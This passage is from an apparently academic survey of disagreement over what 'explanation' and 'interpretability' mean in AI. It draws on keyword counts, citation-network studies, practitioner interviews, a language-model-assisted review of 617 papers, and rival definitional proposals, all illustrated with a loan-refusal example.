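| Natural language autoencoders | Activations at one point | Auditors | Another model can reconstruct the activations, and auditors find real problems |

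Mechanistic interpretability, like feature attribution, aims to describe the model accurately, but it examines the model's internals more closely and usually studies abilities instead of single outputs. Written reasoning looks more like the conversational explanations that Miller wanted, because a user can read it and ask a follow-up question. Monitors read the same text for a different purpose, and can accept omissions that a user could not. If the lender's model mentioned the loan officer's note in some cases and left it out in others, a monitor who read thousands of cases would soon discover the problem. An applicant who saw only their own case, with the note left out, would have no reason to suspect that the officer's opinion had decided the result, and would probably contest the wrong thing.

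## How much agreement there is: counts, citation maps and rival proposals, 2017 to 2026

A list of conflicting definitions shows that researchers can mean different things by "explanation", but not how common the differences are. Since 2017, several groups have looked for direct evidence by counting words, tracing citations, interviewing people and classifying papers, though none of these methods measures meaning itself.

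### Words that appear near "explain"

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers used "interpretability" without an agreed meaning. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) tried to quantify the problem. They gathered conference papers from 2007 to 2016 in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and cognitive science. A program searched the papers for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", then picked out the words that occurred unusually often within a 20-word window around them.

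Cognitive scientists used "explain" and "explanation" far more often than the other three groups. Near these words they mentioned participants, tasks and effects, while the other groups mentioned models and their own kinds of data. Language researchers also often mentioned features and examples, which suggests that they were explaining particular decisions. Machine-learning researchers mentioned methods, algorithms and results, which suggests that they were more interested in how a system works in general.

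These counts are weak evidence of disagreement. A string search counts a sentence such as "we explain our procedure below" the same way as an explanation of a model. Cognitive scientists study the mind, so they would write more about explanation, and about participants, even if everyone shared one definition. A doctor and a car mechanic use different words around "diagnosis" but mean much the same by it. The counts do suggest that cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers were mostly explaining different things before DARPA's programme began work.

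Doran and colleagues also proposed names for four kinds of system. An opaque system gives only a verdict, as the lender would if it kept its formula secret. An interpretable system lets users study the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs, as the published formula does. A comprehensible system adds words or pictures that help users relate the input to the output. A lender that put the single word "income" in its refusal letter would qualify, even if it kept the formula secret. Interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave users to work out the explanation themselves, and two users may reach different ones. Doran and colleagues therefore reserve "truly explainable" for a system that does this reasoning itself and presents the finished argument, for example by combining the word "income" with a store of facts about lending.

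This fits Miller's view that a display of causes is only material for an explanation. But a reasoning program that starts from the word "income" has no information about the model beyond what that word conveys. It could produce a sound argument about lending even if that argument played no part in the refusal. Swartout's XPLAIN avoided this problem because it generated the advisory program from the same facts it later gave as reasons.

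### Who cites whom

In 2018, Abdul and colleagues analysed 289 core papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them. Their citation map included areas as different as cognitive psychology and algorithmic accountability. Some areas were closely connected, while others were mostly isolated.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) found more convergence. Jacovi collected about 5,200 papers on explainable AI, starting with those whose titles and abstracts contained at least two of 20 keywords. In a random sample of 100 papers from this keyword search, 99 were relevant. Such a search works only if researchers have settled on recognisable terms, so this is good evidence that they share a vocabulary. It is not evidence that they share a definition, because the keywords included both "explainability" and "interpretability", and names of methods such as "feature attribution"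 and "saliency". Jacovi acknowledges that the search probably also missed many papers that used other words.

Contact between fields was also growing, as a rising share of papers had authors from two or more fields. Computer scientists writing about explainable AI cited psychologists on the subject more often than psychologists cited them. The reverse was true of medical researchers, who cited computer scientists more often than they were cited in return. There was little contact with law. *Accountable Algorithms* received 44% of the citations that computer scientists gave to legal papers in the collection, and the published percentages are consistent with a total of only 54 such citations. The true contact was somewhat greater, because the database misfiled some papers, including Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the GDPR, which it listed under mathematics.

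Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, expanded Jacovi's collection by adding papers that cited, or were cited by, more than one paper in it. This gave them 20,604 papers, published between 1889 and 2023, with 306,668 citations among them. They then used an algorithm to find groups of papers that cited one another heavily, year by year, and traced 435 research areas over time.

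To identify the field's foundations, they looked for long-lived research areas that had linked many others between 2000 and 2010, and found them in computer science, statistics and psychology. For each large area of recent work, they then calculated what share of the possible citations to each foundation had been made. For example, if a recent area had 100 papers and a foundation had 50, there would be 5,000 possible citations, and 20 actual ones would give a rate of 0.4%.

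They conclude that knowledge transfer from the foundations to current topics is limited and uneven. Computer vision researchers relied more on recent work than on the foundations. Papers on discrimination and fairness drew on the older methods more than papers on the related subjects of hate speech and gender bias did.

Cunningham and Greene also predicted how often two research areas should cite each other, given how similar their texts and citation habits were, and looked for pairs that did so much less than predicted. Research on contrastive explanation and research on conversational systems were one such pair, although on Miller's account they should be closely connected, since people give contrastive explanations in conversation. Researchers who analyse medical images had little contact with work on scientific understanding and idealised models, the subject of Fleisher's defence of LIME.

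Citations show which researchers draw on each other's work, but not whether they share a definition of explanation. Someone can cite Miller in an introduction and then judge a heatmap only by its pixels. Two people who learned the same definition from a textbook may never cite each other. A low citation rate may even mean that a field has absorbed an idea so thoroughly that nobody cites its source. The researchers give the example of statistical work on regression, which stopped forming a separate group after 2010 because papers on many other topics were citing it.

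Jacovi's results are compatible with Cunningham and Greene's. Jacovi measured exchange among papers already about explainable AI, while Cunningham and Greene measured how far recent work draws on older fields. Researchers could collaborate more with one another while reading less earlier work.

### Fifteen people define two words

Interviews show more directly what people mean by a term because the researcher can ask for a definition. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked on explaining language-processing systems. They asked each person to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how the two terms differed.

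Seven of the 15 people thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Yet ten described explainability as explaining a model's output or decision, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model's internals. Since only eight had said the words differed, at least two of the other seven must have given one of these common descriptions. People may therefore agree more when they describe the words than when they are asked directly whether the words differ. There was also some agreement that a useful explanation should reflect what the model does and be easy to understand.

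Industry practitioners defined the terms more consistently than academic researchers did. All 15 participants had used SHAP, LIME or both, but only four found their methods sufficient for their goals.

Dhaini and colleagues caution that the percentages from such a small group don't generalise. They contacted 94 experts, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views than the rest. The participants also worked on one kind of system, and the interviewers did not speak to the people its decisions affect.

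### What 617 papers define and test

The most direct evidence about machine-learning research comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who searched the abstracts of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about what each of the 617 papers claimed.

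They later repeated the exercise with papers from one computer-vision conference and one language-processing conference.

| What the paper claims | Three machine-learning conferences | Computer vision, 2025 | Language processing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new explanation method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
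| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

About 20% of the papers in the main sample emphasised theory, but only 11% defined what they were trying to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely at the theory and found that it typically concerned side issues. The share of papers with user studies, 11%, is far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found in a much broader set of papers, but it is still low for a field whose stated purpose is human understanding.

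The researchers checked the language model's work by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 88%. Because the check was so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare properties. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, the result would be about 10% even if no paper contained a definition. The model might also have missed definitions that were there. The 77% for new methods is more reliable, because errors of that size could not turn a small minority into a large majority. The published percentages for the two extra samples fit totals of only 26 and 56 papers, so those samples are also small.

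The question about definitions also asked only for a formal mathematical definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, provided it specifies what is being explained and to whom. A paper that did this clearly in words would have counted as having no definition. The 11% is therefore better evidence of how often papers give formal definitions than of how many researchers know what they mean.

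To learn about practical experience, they surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, about 71% of them academics. Respondents could name several goals, and 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust, and 53% to debug or improve a model. Only three people mentioned complying with regulations, the purpose that matters most to a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant.

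Their ways of checking whether an explanation was correct were just as varied. The most common, chosen by 44%, was to compare it with what experts believe about the world. Even a perfect description of a model would fail this test if the model had learned something strange. Sanity checks suited to their subject came next at 38%, followed by a numerical measure at 35% and a user study at 12%.

Even so, 76% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This result deserves some weight, since people who use a tool often know whether it helped. But satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Kaur and colleagues' experiments showed that data scientists can be confident about charts they have misread.

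### One definition for everyone

Palacio and colleagues collected a dozen definitions from the literature and found them incompatible or circular, with "explanation" defined by "understanding" and "understanding" left undefined. They then used dictionaries to write new definitions. They define explanation as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. They define interpretation as assigning meaning to that description, such as agreeing that red on a heatmap marks the pixels that mattered most.

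They tried the scheme on LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that writes a diagnosis of bladder cancer and shows which part of the image it attended to for each word. For each method they asked what it takes in and produces, how it does so, and whether its output supports a causal interpretation, which none of the three outputs did. The scheme distinguished LIME and SHAP, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from MDNet, which draws on the network's internal activations. It didn't show which explanation was best. Someone choosing between −12.5 and −30 as income's share in the loan refusal would learn from it that both are descriptions of facts.

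At about the same time, the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher offered another general account in *What Is Interpretability?* They argue that neural networks need no special theory of explanation, because familiar theories from the philosophy of science already apply. In their view, a derivation that explains a network's output is still an explanation even if it is too complex for people to follow. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

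Two general accounts, both meant to end the confusion, disagree about whether a description must aid human understanding to count as an explanation. Palacio and colleagues say it must, while Erasmus and colleagues say it need not, so a complete record of Kimi K3's arithmetic could qualify. NIST and ISO similarly disagree about whether an explanation must be true.

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, offers a mathematical foundation instead of a dictionary. Karimi sorts the questions people ask into three groups: what explains the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, and why it made one decision and not another. All of them, he argues, are questions about causes. The right answer therefore comes from a structural causal model, which has four parts:

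M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩

V is the set of variables the model explains, and U is the set of outside influences it takes as given. F contains an equation for each variable in V, showing how its causes determine it, and P(U) gives the probabilities of the outside influences. Such a model can predict what we would observe, what would happen if someone changed a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

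The loan example shows why this could matter. Under the lender's formula, a steady job alone would raise the refused applicant's score to 50, which is still a refusal. But if getting a steady job would in reality also give this applicant a high income, the applicant would score 90 and get the loan. A correct account of the lender's model would then be bad advice, because the formula has no equation for how jobs affect incomes.

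Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient for answering the questions and that no other model can answer them all correctly. The theorems add less than they seem to. Sufficiency is almost immediate, because an answer is defined as "accurate and complete" only if it matches the true causal model. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions, which is very nearly the conclusion. Karimi defends the result as an ideal to approximate, like the best possible predictor in statistics, which people rarely have.

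Approximating it is hard because data alone often cannot show which of several causal models is correct, and an unmeasured common cause can make two unrelated things look like cause and effect. Even a complete causal model would not settle every dispute. The lender's formula gives us the causes of the score, yet all five pairs of attributions calculated from it are correct answers to different questions. Karimi partly agrees, writing that the causal detail an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective. Palacio and colleagues reject causality as a requirement, because learning that a model is unfair can justify withdrawing it before anyone knows why it is unfair.

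### A definition for each task

If the explanation needed depends on the objective, it may be better to start there. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) ask what each application needs and match that to what a technique can provide. They classify explanations by source, depth and scope. Source is whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself or from an observer's reconstruction. Depth is whether it covers only how the model used the inputs or also how training produced the model. Scope is whether it justifies one decision or teaches the user how the system behaves more generally. The paper seems to predate 2026, since it describes DARPA's programme as work in progress.

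A household robot that surprises its owner may only need to give a plausible explanation that the owner can accept. Someone investigating a self-driving car's accident needs the true reason, and perhaps the training data behind it. So two people can set different standards for an explanation without either being confused. But Sheh and Monteath are willing to prefer an acceptable explanation to a true one in the robot's case, and the Court of Justice would not allow a lender to do the same.

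Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun use decision theory to tie explanation more precisely to a task. According to Hullman's account of their paper in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, researchers who propose a method should state which decision it will improve and how they expect people to use it. Specifying the decision means listing the possible actions, the uncertain facts, the information the decision-maker has, and a rule for scoring the outcome.

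Suppose that a loan officer gets one point for each correct decision and that 80% of applicants would repay. Approving everyone would be right 80% of the time. Hullman and colleagues would then ask three things before judging an explanation:

- **Could any explanation help much?** Imagine an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of each applicant's details. If that person would be right 82% of the time, there are only two points to gain and this is a poor task for testing explanations. If the figure is 95%, there are 15.
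- **Could it add to what the officer already knows?** The officer's own judgments, used as well as possible, might reach 93%. Even if 95% is achievable, an explanation that draws out the remaining information could then add only two points.
- **Does it help in practice?** An experiment compares officers who see the explanation with officers who see only the applicant's details and the prediction.

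An explanation calculated from the applicant's details and the prediction is no use to an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no information. It can help real people only because they don't extract everything from the details themselves.

The approach makes null results easier to interpret. When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be bad or the task may have left little to gain, and many experiments can't show which. The approach also changes what counts as explainable AI. Hullman thinks it ironic that researchers often exclude a model's uncertainty from the subject, since the probability that a prediction is correct directly informs a decision. Bansal and colleagues' experiments used the AI's confidence as the baseline for judging explanations. If stating confidence counts as explaining, those experiments show that one simple explanation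 worked about as well as more elaborate ones.

Scoring an explanation by the decisions it leads to can miss part of its purpose. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI adviser telling a student to avoid physics because she would probably regret it. If she learned that the reason was the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol out of indignation. She would do worse by the adviser's measure but have a good reason for her choice. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong decision problem. Such a case may arise when a refused loan applicant wants to know whether the lender acted lawfully.

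Moshkovitz and colleagues also want each paper to state its purpose and audience, but they leave more room for purposes that are hard to score. They ask for a precise goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They cite counterfactual explanation as a model of clarity because its goal is to find a small change in the input that would alter the output, but they warn that a perfectly faithful counterfactual can still be useless as advice.

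Definitions of this kind make claims testable but hard to combine. Showing that a method helps loan officers, for example, would not show that it helps applicants. To address this, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest checking whether inexpensive automated measures predict success in particular tasks, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

### Doing without the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. In her view, treating a lack of interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions too early. For example, a lender that wants to know whether its model discriminates can compare outcomes across groups.

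Goodman and Flaxman's simulation supports this, since only a comparison of many cases would have revealed the pattern of refusals. Krishnan's argument is weaker when the goal is to let someone contest a decision. CK could not challenge her rating without knowing the reasons for it, so an explanation is hard to replace here. We could still follow Krishnan's advice and talk about contestability instead of explainability, but somebody would have to decide how much information contesting requires, as the Court of Justice had to do.

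In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 49 researchers, including Karimi, call for the field to change direction. They offer a glossary of provisional definitions instead of universal ones, and in it they often put the field's "explanations" in quotation marks. They criticize only post-hoc explanations meant to win or calibrate users' trust. In a language-model count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about a quarter of papers are mainly about post-hoc explanation, and half are mainly about models designed to be interpretable. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to much of what other people call explainable AI.

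They mainly argue that an explanation detailed enough to capture a complex model will overwhelm users, while one that users can follow will misrepresent the model. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed as a safeguard because they did not help the clinicians notice the bias, although the drop in accuracy may have come from the advice itself.

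The dilemma depends partly on the paper's narrow definition of explainable AI. According to the glossary, if the approximate model that explains a black box were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box. This definition therefore makes any explanation unfaithful, or of unknown faithfulness, before anyone has tested it. A statement such as "With a high income, we would have approved you" avoids the dilemma because it is short, true and easy to check by running the lender's model.

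The 49 researchers want to replace explanations for users with testing and certification of AI systems by qualified experts. They compare this to paracetamol, which people have used safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. They would also develop scientific foundations for studying AI, adapt systems to particular groups of users, and continue to study models' internals without presenting the findings as explanations of the world. Certification could give a loan officer good reason to rely on a model, but it would not tell a refused applicant what to correct or dispute, so a lender would still need another way to meet its legal duties.

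### Whether a field needs an agreed definition

Ehsan and Riedl argued in 2024 that a single definition of explainable AI is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. Different groups have different needs, and standardising the term too early could exclude useful ideas. The field's history gives this some support, since researchers found the flaws in saliency maps, LIME and SHAP without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

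Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three versions of this reply. One is that many current methods are too flawed to build foundations on yet. They answer that foundations can consist of clear goals and evaluations for future methods, and need not be theorems about existing ones. Another is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. They accept this, but expect careful groundwork to achieve more in the long run and avoid wasting effort on dead ends.

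The last is that agreement will emerge from practice, as theory followed working methods in deep learning. They think this is unlikely because builders of explanation methods have no signal of progress as clear as better predictions, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

This answer is persuasive, but it supports agreement on tests more than agreement on definitions. Deep-learning researchers made progress without a shared definition of learning or intelligence because they could compare scores on the same data. Work on adversarial attacks, which Palacio and colleagues use as a warning, suggests that tests and definitions are hard to separate. To run a fair test, researchers had to define what counted as a small change and what the attacker knew, but they did not need a general theory of what an attack is.
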